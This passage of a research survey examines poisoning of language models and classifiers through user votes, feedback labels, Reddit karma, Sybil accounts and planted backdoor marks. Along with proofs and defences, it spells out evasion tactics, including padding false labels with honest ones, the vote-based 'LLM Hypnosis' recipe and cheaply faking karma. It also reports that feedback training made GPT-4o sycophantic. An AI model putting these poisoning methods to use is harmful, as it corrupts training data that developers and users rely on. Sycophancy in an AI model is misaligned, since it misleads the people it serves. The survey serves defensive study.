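"Trust" is the probability that the checking model assigns to the label the user chose, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the message itself counts relative to the user's other labels. Suppose α is 0.5, the filter removes messages that score below 0.5, and a user has marked an ambiguous message as safe. The model gives that label a probability of 0.6. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the score is 0.75 and the message stays. If they average 0.2, the score is 0.4 and the filter removes the same message with the same label.

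The error rates depended heavily on the kind of troll:

| Filter | Helpers only | Trolls who give 80% wrong labels | Trolls who mark everything safe | "Gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Messages judged alone | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Whole users removed | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Users removed, then messages | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Weighted score | 4% | 15% | 17% | 30% |
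| Perfect filter | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Gaslight trolls send only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise, such as insults without swear words, and mark them all as safe. Every real filter in the table did more harm than good against them. Ju and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the training data had no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the checking model couldn't learn what was wrong with them. They consider such trolls realistic, and a careful attacker would have good reason to behave this way.

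The researchers then tried the weighted score on 527 real messages that BlenderBot 3 users had written and paid reviewers had judged. It identified the bad messages better than a filter that looked at each message alone. This time the checking model was an existing safety classifier trained on other data, so the trolls had no influence over it. Like the outlier detectors that Paudice and colleagues built for spam, the method benefits from trusted examples.

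Xu and colleagues used 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to train a reward model, a classifier that predicts whether people will consider a reply good. Trained on all the votes, the model agreed with paid reviewers on 80.7% of test messages. User-level filtering, which removed votes from untrustworthy users, raised this only to 82.0%. Training instead on 22,928 labels from paid reviewers, about a quarter as many, gave 88.8%.

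The filter may have helped so little because honest disagreement can look like an attack, as with the misogyny labels. Reviewers saw nothing wrong with 46% of the replies that users had marked as inappropriate. In conversations with little trolling, the figure was still 44%.

Learning from users improved the chatbot overall. The researchers trained a reward model on votes, paid labels and existing safety data, then used it to decide which of the chatbot's past replies a new version should imitate or avoid. Reviewers rated 94.4% of the new version's replies as good, up from 85.3% for the original.

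### One attacker with many accounts

All the user-level methods assume that a troll keeps using the same account. Ju and colleagues did not test an attacker who spreads false labels over many accounts, but the way the filters work suggests that this would make them less effective.

Suppose an attacker wants to get 100 false labels into the training data. If ten accounts send ten each, nearly every label from those accounts is false, so the accounts should stand out. If 100 accounts send one each, the filter has only one message from which to assess each account.

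The attacker can do better by having each account send nine honest labels along with the false one. An account that disagrees with the model 10% of the time looks like an ordinary person who makes mistakes. Under the weighted score, the honest labels also protect the false one. If the model gives the false label a probability of 0.3, a filter that judges it alone will remove it. But if the account's other labels average 0.9, the score is (0.5 × 0.3) + (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.6, and the label stays. A compromised account may already have this protection, because its real owner has supplied the honest history.

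To do this, the attacker has to submit 900 honest labels, which also improve the model slightly, but a program could write them. The company could group accounts that share a device or a payment card, or that send very similar messages, and score each group as one user. If it can't find the groups, the result depends mostly on the share of accounts the attacker controls.

### How votes can teach a falsehood

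Developers use votes and other ratings for preference training, a kind of fine-tuning that makes a model more likely to give the sorts of answers people rated highly. Votes on websites can also influence which pages a developer selects for pretraining, but votes in a chatbot rate the chatbot's own answers. Many researchers thought preference training mainly changed a model's tone and style. Users can also only vote on answers the model has written, which seems to leave little room for planting a false fact.

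*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to poison a chatbot using only prompts and feedback votes. The attacker asks the chatbot to choose at random between a true sentence and a false one, then upvotes the response if it gives the false sentence and downvotes it if it gives the true one. The company then has a record of users preferring a false sentence that its own model wrote.

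The random choice matters because of how the training works. Hilel and colleagues used a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns directly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. For each vote, it tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. r is the logarithm of the answer's current probability divided by its probability in a frozen copy of the original model, so it rises as the answer becomes more likely. z measures how far the model has moved from that copy overall, β controls how strongly training keeps the model near the copy, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. After a thumbs-up, making the answer more likely reduces the loss.

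A false sentence that the chatbot already gives about half the time suits this attack. It appears often enough for the attacker to vote it up, and training can still make it more likely.

The attacker also needs the false sentence to appear when other people ask an ordinary question. In a stronger version of the attack, the prompt ends with such a question so that the model learns to connect the two.

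### Wags, headlines and insecure code

Hilel and colleagues tested the attack on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion parameters. They first tried to teach it about things they had invented, including a jungle animal called a "wag". They trained it on 2,000 votes, 200 from the simulated attacker and the rest from a public dataset standing in for honest users. They then gave it questions with one false and one normal answer, and counted how often it assigned the false answer a higher probability.

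The untouched model preferred the false answer 5% of the time. The basic attack raised this to 51%, and the version with the ordinary question raised it to 65%. An attacker who could write directly into the training data raised it to 97%. The model's score on a general-knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only such scores would have missed the attack.

The second test used four false news stories, among them that Apple had cancelled production of the iPhone 17 and that the S&P 500 share index had fallen 9% in a day. For each combination of attacker's votes and ordinary votes, the researchers trained the model 240 times:

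| Attacker's votes | Ordinary votes | Attacker's share of votes | False story preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 33% | 85% |
| 0 | 10,000 | 0% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 9% | 73% |

Unlike vgel's experiment with the invented app, this experiment varied the amount of clean data separately from the amount of poison. With five times as many ordinary votes, the attacker's share fell from a third to an eleventh, but the attack weakened by only 12 percentage points. For this attack, the number of poisoned votes seems to matter more than their share.

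The researchers expected the ordinary votes to have little effect, though, because those votes concerned unrelated subjects and came from a dataset that Zephyr's developers had already used to train it. On a real service, some honest users would ask about Apple or the S&P 500 and vote down false answers. The experiment doesn't show how many such users it would take to cancel the attack.

The third test taught the model to write insecure code. The attacker's votes favoured code that contacts a cryptocurrency exchange without checking its security certificate, which lets a third party intercept the connection. After the attack, the model preferred the insecure version 53% of the time, up from at most 3%. Hilel and colleagues write that a few hundred poisoned votes are enough to shift a model's behaviour, but this test used 2,000, which was 40% of the 5,000 votes in the training data.

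All these percentages come from having the model choose between two given answers, so they don't show how often it would bring up the false story in a normal conversation. Even without an attack, it preferred the false headlines about a third of the time. The researchers tested only one small model and one training method, and they simulated the votes instead of casting them on a public chatbot.

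One person could cast 200 votes from a single account, but a company that checked users' records might notice that the account did little except ask for random choices and vote on them. Spreading the votes over 200 accounts would hide that pattern, but the company could still search for the prompts, which would resemble one another.

### Who trains on votes

The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpacexAI allow the companies to train on some user chats, but don't show how much weight a feedback vote has in training.

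Votes from ordinary users have shifted the general manner of at least one widely used model, without an attacker's involvement. Hilel and colleagues point to OpenAI's disclosure in April 2025 that training on user feedback had unexpectedly made GPT-4o "sycophantic", meaning too eager to flatter and agree with people. Using votes to plant one specific falsehood may be harder when millions of other people are also voting.

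Most commercial developers reveal little about how they process feedback. Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that private filters may already block their attack, and they contacted major developers to help them guard against it. Meta's researchers described their filters in detail, but those filters were for a research chatbot in 2022, and companies may use different ones today.

A developer can also reduce the risk by relying less on users' votes. In the BlenderBot 3 data, adding the filtered votes to the paid reviewers' labels raised the reward model's accuracy only from 88.8% to 89.2%. A company that can afford reviewers might leave out the votes, and an attacker's votes would then have no direct effect on the reward model.

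## Votes and popularity as signs of good training text

A developer that ignores votes on its chatbot's answers may still depend on votes cast elsewhere. OpenAI used Reddit users' votes to choose which web pages to train GPT-2 on, and anyone with a Reddit account could take part.

### Three karma

In 2019, Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They wanted to train it on text about as many subjects as possible. Common Crawl was varied enough, but many of its pages were unintelligible, and paying people to sort a whole crawl would have been extremely expensive. So they collected the pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma (roughly upvotes minus downvotes). They took the score as a rough sign that other users had found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny".

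The rule produced 45 million links. The researchers left out links created after December 2017, extracted the text, removed duplicates and Wikipedia pages, and cleaned the data further. The resulting dataset, WebText, contained slightly over 8 million documents and 40 GB of text. The text came from the linked pages, not the Reddit discussions about them, so an attacker would have needed a website as well as some accounts.

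The rule seems to have worked for sorting honest pages. The largest version of GPT-2 set new records on seven of eight language tests without training on any of them, though its size also helped.

The threshold offered little protection against dishonest pages. Someone who had put up a page praising a made-up water filter could post the link from one account and upvote it from three others, or from two if the poster's own vote counts towards the score. Honest users might vote the post down, but in a forum with few readers perhaps nobody would. The threshold was the same for a forum with twenty members as for one with millions.

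The same four accounts could also promote any number of pages. To supply 0.1% of WebText's documents, an attacker would have needed about 8,000 pages in the final dataset and 24,000 votes, three for each page. At the 2022/23 study's price for fake likes, a tenth of a cent each, the votes would have cost €24. Votes on Reddit may cost more, and Reddit might notice four accounts that always vote together. Even so, writing 8,000 different pages would have been much more work than promoting them.

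Radford and colleagues don't mention faked votes in their description of the dataset. There is no public case of anyone poisoning WebText on purpose, and before the paper came out, outsiders had no reason to think that three karma would get a page into a language model's training data.

### Who copied the rule

Once the rule was public, builders of open datasets copied it. OpenWebText, a 2019 imitation of WebText, took Reddit links with more than 3 karma, according to *Zero-shot Text Classification With Generative Language Models* (2019). Its successor, OpenWebText2, made up 10% by weight of the Pile, a large open training set that Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) describe in *The Pile*.

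OpenWebText2 changed the rule slightly. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) explains that OpenWebText2's builders added up a link's score over all the Reddit posts containing it and dropped links that totaled less than 3. If every new post starts with one point for its author's own vote, someone could have reached the threshold just by posting the same link three times, though downvotes on any of the posts would have reduced the total. The dataset covers posts up to April 2020, so it includes about a year in which anyone could have read about the rule and posted links to meet it.

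Reddit's votes also affected pages that nobody had posted there. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish good text from raw Common Crawl pages, using WebText, Wikipedia and books as examples of good text. It then favoured the pages that scored highest, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) reports that the filter removed about 98.7% of the data. *AboutMe* (2024) reports that the Pile's builders used OpenWebText2 in the same way to filter their own Common Crawl pages.

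Fake votes would have had less effect on such a classifier than on WebText itself. When *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's filter, a third of the good examples, about 80 million words, came from OpenWebText. A handful of planted pages would hardly change what the classifier learned, so an attacker would have to plant enough to make up a noticeable share of the text.

Some later developers dropped the link rule. The list of LLaMA's sources that vgel quotes, for example, contains no collection of Reddit links. But *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project for comparing training sets, still tried using votes, by giving a filter posts paired with their top-voted answers as examples of good text. vgel complains that AI companies design their filters to remove poor text, not hostile text. Such a filter would accept a well-written page with a few bought votes.

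### The counters of r/counting

A few Reddit users accidentally influenced OpenAI's models through the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from a separate sample of text.

GPT-2's tokenizer started with 256 single bytes, which can represent any text. The program that built it found the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurred most often in the sample, joined them into a new token, and counted again with the new token included. After "t" and "h" had become "th", for example, "th" and "e" could become "the". The program repeated this until the vocabulary had 50,257 tokens. It chose pairs only by how often they occurred, so a username that was common enough in the sample could become a token, just as an ordinary word could.

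On the Reddit forum r/counting, people count upwards together, one number per comment. They had nearly reached 5,000,000 by February 2023, according to a news report quoted in *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words* (2023). One user, davidjl123, had posted there 163,477 times, as Willison notes in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. The token made from that username, "davidjl", lacks the digits because Radford and colleagues had prevented the tokenizer from joining different kinds of characters. The usernames of SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan and several other counters also became tokens.

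Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found these tokens by chance and described them in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. They were grouping GPT's tokens by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside a model, and the same strange names kept turning up. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it wrote "distribute", and for "TheNitromeFan" it wrote "182". An older OpenAI model answered some of the other tokens with insults.

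After testing the whole vocabulary, the two researchers listed 133 tokens as "truly weird", and people began to call them glitch tokens. Only some were usernames. Their *SolidGoldMagikarp III: Glitch token archaeology* traced others to online shops, computer-game logs and a Japanese mobile game. They think the counters' names came from a leaderboard called the "Hall of Counters". Within weeks, OpenAI changed ChatGPT to handle the tokens better, but GPT-4 still misread "davidjl" in June 2023.

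The likely cause is that some names are common in the text used to build the tokenizer but almost absent from the text used to train the model. A model learns what a token means from the training passages in which it appears, so it never learns how to use the tokens for these names. Rumbelow and Watkins offered this as a partial explanation.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, supported it with tests on many models. They picked out the tokens whose stored numbers looked least trained, then checked whether the model could repeat them. For OLMo, whose training data is public, they also counted how often each token had appeared, and the counts closely matched their measure.

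The mismatch was worst in models that reused another model's tokenizer. Land and Bartolo confirmed that 67 of 999 candidate tokens were faulty in the largest GPT-2, compared with 200 of 999 in GPT-J, which used GPT-2's tokenizer but different training data. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was among the faulty tokens in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. GPT-NeoX, whose developers built the tokenizer from the same text they trained the model on, had only 10 faulty tokens.

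Sometimes a single document is enough to add tokens to a model's vocabulary. Land and Bartolo traced several tokens of Swiss German dialect in StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, to one file of solutions to a word game. They also found tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary that seem to come from Chinese advertisements. They suggest limiting how much any one document can contribute to a tokenizer. That would have kept out the tokens from the word game, but perhaps not those from the counters, whose comments fill thousands of pages.

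None of this was an attack, since the counters were playing a game and the advertisers presumably wanted customers. The glitch tokens show that a few very active accounts can leave a lasting trace in a widely used model. But the trace was a name that the model responded to badly when somebody typed it, and nobody had chosen what that response would be. An attacker who wants a model to recommend a water filter needs much more control over its output.

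### Training on popular tweets

Even a genuine high score may be a poor sign of quality. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* with a million public tweets from 2021 to 2023. Their "junk" tweets were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. The control tweets were longer than 100 tokens and had none of these. Each set contained 1.22 million tokens.

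The researchers took four finished models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters and continued their pretraining on one set or the other, going through it three times. They then fine-tuned every model on the same 5,000 examples of instructions and answers, so that it could still follow the test questions. For the largest of the four, Llama 3 8B, they also tried randomly chosen tweets and C4, a cleaned collection of ordinary web pages. Its scores out of 100 were as follows:

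| Further training on | Science questions, with reasoning | Using information in long texts | Risk of following harmful requests (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long tweets with no reactions | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Web pages (C4) | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

The short, popular tweets did the most damage on all three tests. But on the science questions, training on ordinary web pages caused a drop more than half as large, so much of the loss came from the extra training rather than anything specific to popular tweets. On long texts, the web pages did little harm, while random tweets did nearly as much harm as popular ones.

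After training on the junk, the model often answered without reasoning, including in 75% of its wrong answers on the science questions. On a personality questionnaire, its psychopathy score rose to 75.7, compared with 39.7 for the control. A simpler explanation than "brain rot" is that a model trained on short, punchy posts learns to write short, punchy answers.

The other models were harmed less or in different ways. Qwen3 4B, the newest, scored 86.4 on the science questions after training on junk and 90.3 after training on the control tweets, and the two versions were less than a point apart on long texts. Llama 3 70B, a much larger model, lost 5 points on a version of the science test without written reasoning, but the researchers compared it only with the untouched model, not with a control.

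Xing and colleagues repeated the experiment with one criterion at a time to separate the effects of popularity and length. Choosing tweets by popularity alone lowered the science score by 16.6 points relative to its control, and choosing them by shortness alone lowered it by 10.0, so popularity had an effect of its own, at least on reasoning. Shortness did more damage than popularity did on long texts, and much more on harmful requests.

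The model's training text did not include the number of likes, however, so the popular tweets must have harmed it through their wording. The short, popular tweets were, for example, angrier and more negative than the control tweets, and more often about the person writing. If an attacker bought 500 likes for a careful explanation of photosynthesis, the explanation would be no worse for a model to learn from. The experiment therefore did not test the effect of fake likes themselves.

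In a separate test, Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort tweets by content instead, counting clickbait, conspiracy theories and similar material as junk. Three human annotators agreed with its labels 76% of the time. Training on this junk lowered the science score from 76.6 to 67.7, but the loss disappeared once a fifth of the training text was good.

### How much of the damage could be undone

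Xing and colleagues tried several ways to repair the Llama model trained on short, popular tweets. Asking it to criticise and correct its own answers made the problem worse. Criticism from GPT-4o-mini restored the missing reasoning, but that repair relied partly on a stronger model.

More training repaired only part of the damage. The researchers raised the number of fine-tuning examples from 5,000 to 50,000, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. They also tried further pretraining on up to 2.4 million tokens of web pages, which was less effective. The best repaired models still trailed the original by 17.3 points on the science questions (down from about 20), 9 on long texts (down from about 23) and 17.4 on harmful requests (down from about 27). They regained more than half of the ability they had lost with long texts, but little of their lost reasoning ability. A developer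 with far more data and computing power than a university group might do better.

Making each adjustment to the weights a tenth as large during training prevented most of the damage. The model trained on junk then scored 87.6 on long texts, against 91.9 for the control. Reducing the proportion of junk also helped. With one fifth junk and four fifths control tweets, the model scored within a point of the control on science and matched it on long texts.

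Both results make the experiment a poor guide to ordinary pretraining, where tweets are mixed with trillions of tokens of other text. The experiment is more relevant to a developer who updates a finished model with a batch of new social-media posts. Xing and colleagues had this situation in mind, and they don't claim that their proportions match any real training set.

The experiment also doesn't show that OpenAI's rule was a mistake. Three karma is a low threshold that mostly excludes pages nobody liked, and OpenAI used it to select linked pages, not the posts themselves. A threshold of 500 reactions selects for whatever spreads fastest. Both scores are easy to fake, and a high score does not guarantee good text.

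Xing and colleagues suggest that developers screen posts by engagement, in effect treating high popularity in a short post as a warning sign. Someone could also exploit that rule with fake likes. At a tenth of a cent per like, it would cost about 50 cents to push a rival's short post over the 500-like threshold and get it excluded from the training data.

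## How large a share of the accounts an attacker needs

Two theoretical results concern the share of a system's users that an attacker needs to control. In the first, a group much smaller than 1% of users controls how a classifier treats an unusual mark. The second is a proof that no training method can fully protect a model from a minority of poisoners when honest users differ from one another.

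### Freelancers with marked résumés

Suppose a website for freelancers uses a classifier to identify people's skills from their résumés. Some freelancers agree to add the same unobtrusive formatting mark to their résumés and to list themselves as web developers. If the classifier learns to connect the mark with web development, it will label anyone who adds the mark a web developer.

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, call this "planting a signal". Technically it is a backdoor, with the mark as its trigger. The group makes up a share α of the users. Its success, S, is the probability that the classifier gives the desired label to an ordinary résumé once somebody has added the mark. Hardt and colleagues prove a lower bound on it:

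S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ × ((1 − ε) × gap + ε) / (1 − 2ε)

Here ξ is the share of honest résumés that already look like marked ones. The gap shows how strongly those honest résumés favour some other label. It is the largest difference, for any such résumé, between the probability of the likeliest label and that of the desired one, so it can't exceed 1. ε measures how far the classifier falls short of a perfect one, which would always choose the most common label for a given résumé. It is 0 for a perfect classifier, and the bound is useful only while ε stays below 0.5. (This is the corrected formula of 2024, after Etienne Gauthier, a researcher at Inria in Paris, found a mistake in the original treatment of ε.)

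With a perfect classifier and the largest possible gap, the last fraction equals 1 and only α and ξ matter. The guaranteed success is then:

| Honest résumés that carry the mark | Group is 0.1% of users | Group is 1% | Group is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | no guarantee | 1% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

The proof compares how often each side submits the same résumé. Suppose a marked résumé makes up a fraction q of the group's résumés and a fraction h of the honest ones. The group's copies then make up a fraction αq of the combined data, all with the label the group wants, and the honest copies make up (1 − α)h, at worst all with one other label. A perfect classifier picks the label with the larger share, so the group can lose only where the ratio (1 − α)h / αq is at least 1. Averaging this ratio over all the group's résumés cancels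 the q's and gives at most (1 − α)ξ / α. If the average is 0.1, the ratio can reach 1 for at most a tenth of the group's résumés, so the group succeeds on at least 90% of them.

A group therefore needs to be about ten times as large as the set of honest users who happen to carry the mark, however small both are. Under the formula, a group of any size succeeds completely if nobody else uses the mark. A real model needs some examples to learn from, so this can't be literally true, but it fits later experiments in which about 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in language models of very different sizes.

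### Fewer than 125 résumés

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 real résumés from a large freelancing site. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on 25,000 of them to predict which of ten IT skills each person had, and kept the other 4,783 for testing. In more than 2,000 training runs, they varied the size of the group, then added the mark to every test résumé and counted how often the model predicted the group's chosen skill.

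When the group could change both text and labels, the researchers tried shares of up to 1% of the training data. The group consistently controlled the model with well under 0.5% (fewer than 125 résumés).

Freelancers may not be able to choose their labels, for example if the site tests their skills. In a second version, the group could only add the mark to résumés that already had the desired label. It had to mark about 10% of those résumés, or between 1% and 5% of the whole training set depending on how common the skill was, before the model reliably included the skill among its predictions. Even then, the model did not reliably rank the skill first. As in Price's experiment with the Twitter bot detector, control over the labels made a large difference.

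When the model was trained for more passes over the data, a smaller group could steer it, which matches the role of ε in the formula. Random errors in the honest data also helped the group. When the researchers scrambled the labels of some résumés, the text-only version became much better at getting its skill ranked first, because the evidence for competing labels was weaker.

### One person or 125

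The formula applies whether 125 résumés belong to 125 people or to one, because the training program receives the same files either way. α can therefore also be the share of accounts that a Sybil attacker controls. The theorem does assume that the group's résumés were a random sample of ordinary ones before its members changed them, so an owner of fake profiles would have to copy or invent convincing résumés. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) shows that a guarantee of this kind still holds when the group's data differ from everyone else's, but weakens in proportion to the difference.

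Willing members are harder to organise than fake ones, because a Sybil attacker has nobody to persuade. Hardt and colleagues borrow a simple model from economics, in which a freelancer who joins bears a cost c and receives a benefit S, while one who stays out still receives part of the benefit, γS. Joining is worthwhile only if S is greater than c / (1 − γ). If outsiders get half the benefit and c is 0.2, on a scale where full success is worth 1, the group must already have reached a success of 0.4 before the next person has a reason to join. Many groups would never get that far.

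Real members bring information that fake ones lack. In *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) study groups that pool their members' data to estimate what everyone else's looks like before choosing a strategy. The error in these estimates shrinks with the square root of the number of members, so the group's absolute size matters as well as its share. They conclude that larger platforms may be more vulnerable, since 1% of their users is a bigger group. An attacker would learn nothing about other users from a thousand invented profiles, but might from a thousand hijacked accounts.

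Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial". Their freelancers change their own data because the platform's interests differ from theirs, and each freelancer counts only once. A Sybil attacker makes one person's wish look like the wish of many. Some campaigns fall between these two cases. *Sync or Sink* (2025) cites a news story about one in which Taylor Swift's fans shared tips on making the old version of an album disappear when she released a new one. The fans were real people, but the owner of the old recording would probably have considered the campaign harmful.

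Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, object to the usual words "attacker" and "defender" because they imply that the system deserves defending. They also admit that people could use their findings for worse purposes. The objection is reasonable, but an action can still be unfair to others even if its members consent to it. If the system takes everybody with the mark for a web developer, some clients will hire people who can't do the job, and developers who never heard of the mark will lose work.

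### Rivals as an accidental defence

Hardt and colleagues studied one group at a time. Karan and colleagues repeated the résumé task with two groups, each using its own mark to obtain its own label. In some pairs, both groups succeeded almost every time when acting alone but only about 25% of the time when acting at the same time.

Some of the worst interference occurred between groups with no apparent conflict. In one pair, the groups used different marks and wanted different labels, so they should not have affected each other. But the model's tokenizer converted both marks into the same token, so the groups were in effect competing to attach different labels to one mark. One of them needed nearly twice as many members as the other to succeed. When two groups with different marks wanted the same label, neither lost much effectiveness.

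The researchers also had groups of 10, 20 or 50 MovieLens users change their ratings of chosen films. Two groups promoting different films helped each other, while a group promoting films and a group demoting other films hindered each other. This happened even though the researchers had picked groups with very different tastes. A group's size mattered more than how alike its members were.

Battiloro and colleagues give a formula for such conflicts among any number of groups. Each rival lowers a group's guarantee by the rival's share of users multiplied by how strongly the rival's data link the group's mark to a different label. An ally whose data link the mark to the same label raises the guarantee. A platform could exploit this by adding correctly labelled examples that contain the mark, but it would have to discover the mark first.

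### Training as an average

A small group that uses a rare mark has that part of the data to itself. El-Mhamdi and colleagues study what happens when poisoners compete with honest users to influence the whole model.

Their argument starts from how training works. At each step, the training program works out how to change every weight so that the model fits a user's data better. It does this using the gradient, the rate at which the model's error changes with each weight. The result is a vector, a list with one number for each weight. The program averages these vectors over the users and changes the weights accordingly. Suppose that five users' posts would each raise a weight by 1, and a sixth user's would lower it by 5. The average change is zero, so the sixth user has cancelled out the other five.

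One remedy is to limit the length of each vector. El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume such a limit, Δ, and suppose that f of the N users are poisoners, who may send any vector within it. They then ask how accurately a program can recover the average of the honest users' vectors if it receives all N vectors without being told which users are honest.

Take 1,000 users, 50 of them poisoners, and look at a single direction in which vectors can point. The program receives 950 vectors of −Δ and 50 of +Δ. Two different worlds could have produced them:

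| Vectors received | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| 900 of −Δ | honest | honest |
| 50 more of −Δ | honest | poisoners |
| 50 of +Δ | poisoners | honest |
| **Average of the honest users** | **−Δ** | **−0.895Δ** |

In world B, the honest average is (−900Δ + 50Δ) / 950, or about −0.895Δ, so the two honest averages are about 0.105Δ apart. Since the program receives the same vectors in both worlds, it must give the same answer in both. Its best answer is the midpoint, which is wrong by about 0.053Δ in both worlds. Any other answer is further off in one of them.

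The general proof follows the same steps. In world A, the N − f users who send −Δ are honest, so the honest average is −Δ. In world B, the honest users are N − 2f who send −Δ and f who send +Δ, and their average is

(−(N − 2f)Δ + fΔ) / (N − f) = −Δ + 2fΔ / (N − f).

The honest averages in the two worlds differ by 2fΔ / (N − f), so any single answer a method gives must be off by at least half that distance, fΔ / (N − f), in one of them.

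In this example, most of the protection comes from the limit Δ itself, and cleverer methods add little. A plain average of the 1,000 vectors is −0.9Δ, which is wrong by 0.1Δ in world A and by 0.005Δ in world B. A filter that throws out the 50 unusual vectors is exactly right in world A. In world B it removes the vectors of 50 honest people, keeps those of all the poisoners, and is wrong by 0.105Δ, slightly more than the plain average's largest error.

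### Why disagreement leaves room for poisoners

The program can't detect the 50 poisoners in world A because it must allow for world B, in which 50 honest people have an unusual view. If the platform knew that honest users always sent nearly the same vector, it could rule out world B.

Suppose the 950 honest users all want a certain weight to change by between 0.99 and 1.01. A program that sorts the 1,000 proposals and takes the middle one will get a number in that range, whatever the other 50 send. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite proofs that learning can resist poisoning when most users are honest and each supplies enough data of the same kind. A photograph classifier comes closer to meeting these conditions, because most people agree on whether a picture shows a ship.

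People agree much less about how to finish a sentence. Fifty accounts that all name the same greatest tennis player could be a campaign or a fan club. The scrambled résumé labels had a similar effect, because disorder among honest users made the group's signal relatively stronger.

Even people with identical opinions look different if they have written little, because a few posts don't reliably show someone's usual language. The typical error shrinks only with the square root of the number of posts, so it is a tenth as large for a user with 100 posts as for a user with one. On a site where most people rarely post, a poisoner can hide among these chance differences as well as among real disagreements.

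### From vectors to posts

In the proof, poisoners can send any vector within the limit. Somebody with a Reddit account can send only text, and the training program computes the vector from it, so the theorem might seem irrelevant to data poisoning.

A user who can only submit data can do about as much harm to simple models as one who can send any vectors they like. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a proof of this for linear and logistic regression, in a setting where each user also has a personalised model. The proof relies on these models being convex, which roughly means that their error has a single lowest point and training always moves towards it.

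Because neural networks are not convex, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tried to turn harmful vectors into data by experiment. They chose a vector that would damage an image classifier, then searched for images that would make the training program compute something close to that vector. They searched with a technique that other researchers had developed to reconstruct private photographs from vectors. When as few as 1% of the training images were poisoned, the classifier did no better than guessing.

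The images were less effective overall than sending harmful vectors directly. Each image consisted of 3,072 numbers, far fewer than the network's weights, so the attacker couldn't produce every possible vector. However, the attacker could see the model's current weights and add fresh poison at every step of training, which are great advantages over anyone posting on a forum. The experiment shows that data can do this kind of damage to a neural network, but it gives little indication of how many ordinary accounts an attacker would need.

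Hardt and colleagues use the same averaging to calculate when a group can get exactly the model it wants, again for convex models. Honest users' data will usually pull the weights away from that target, and the group must pull back just as hard. If honest users pull with an average strength of 1 and each group member can pull with strength 9, the group needs 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, of the users. If the target already fits honest users' data nearly as well as the model they would produce alone, their data pulls less and the group can be smaller. Manipulating beliefs about a subject few people care about should therefore take fewer accounts than reversing a popular opinion.

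### What the theorem leaves open

The title of El-Mhamdi and colleagues' paper, *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, goes well beyond what its theorem proves. The two worlds are a worst case, in which users are at opposite extremes and the platform has only their vectors to go on. A real platform also has account ages, payment details, posting times and perhaps some trusted examples, any of which could help it tell world A from world B.

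The bound is also on distance, which is a poor guide to harm. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a model with 10¹² weights and one malicious user in every thousand. However good the defence, the squared distance between the estimated and true averages can be as large as a million, which is an unavoidable error of 1,000. They assume that Δ grows with the square root of the number of weights, so Δ is a million here. The error is therefore a thousandth of Δ, or about 0.001 for a typical weight.

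A shift of that size might have no practical effect or a large one. In the résumé experiment, fewer than 125 of 25,000 résumés could have moved a plain average of length-limited vectors by at most about 1% of Δ per step, yet they determined the model's prediction for every marked résumé. Honest résumés rarely contained the mark, so they did not counteract these shifts, and many small steps in the same direction added up.

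In another respect, the theorem understates the platform's problem, because it treats the honest average as the right answer. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that honest users also write hateful and false posts. A campaign can like and share the honest posts that suit it, which encourages people to write more of them. This shifts the honest average in the campaign's favor, so even a program that recovers it perfectly will learn what the campaign wanted.

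The main practical difficulty for language models is that web datasets rarely record who wrote what. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that developers can usually trace data to the people who provided it. This is plausible for a recommender or a chatbot, but not for crawled forum comments. In ordinary pretraining, a person who writes a thousand posts also counts roughly a thousand times as much as someone who writes one.

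### Equal weight for every user

A platform that knows who wrote each post could give every user the same total weight. Suppose 999 honest users have written one post each and a spammer has written 1,001. The spammer controls just over half of the data if every post counts equally, but only 0.1% if every user counts equally.

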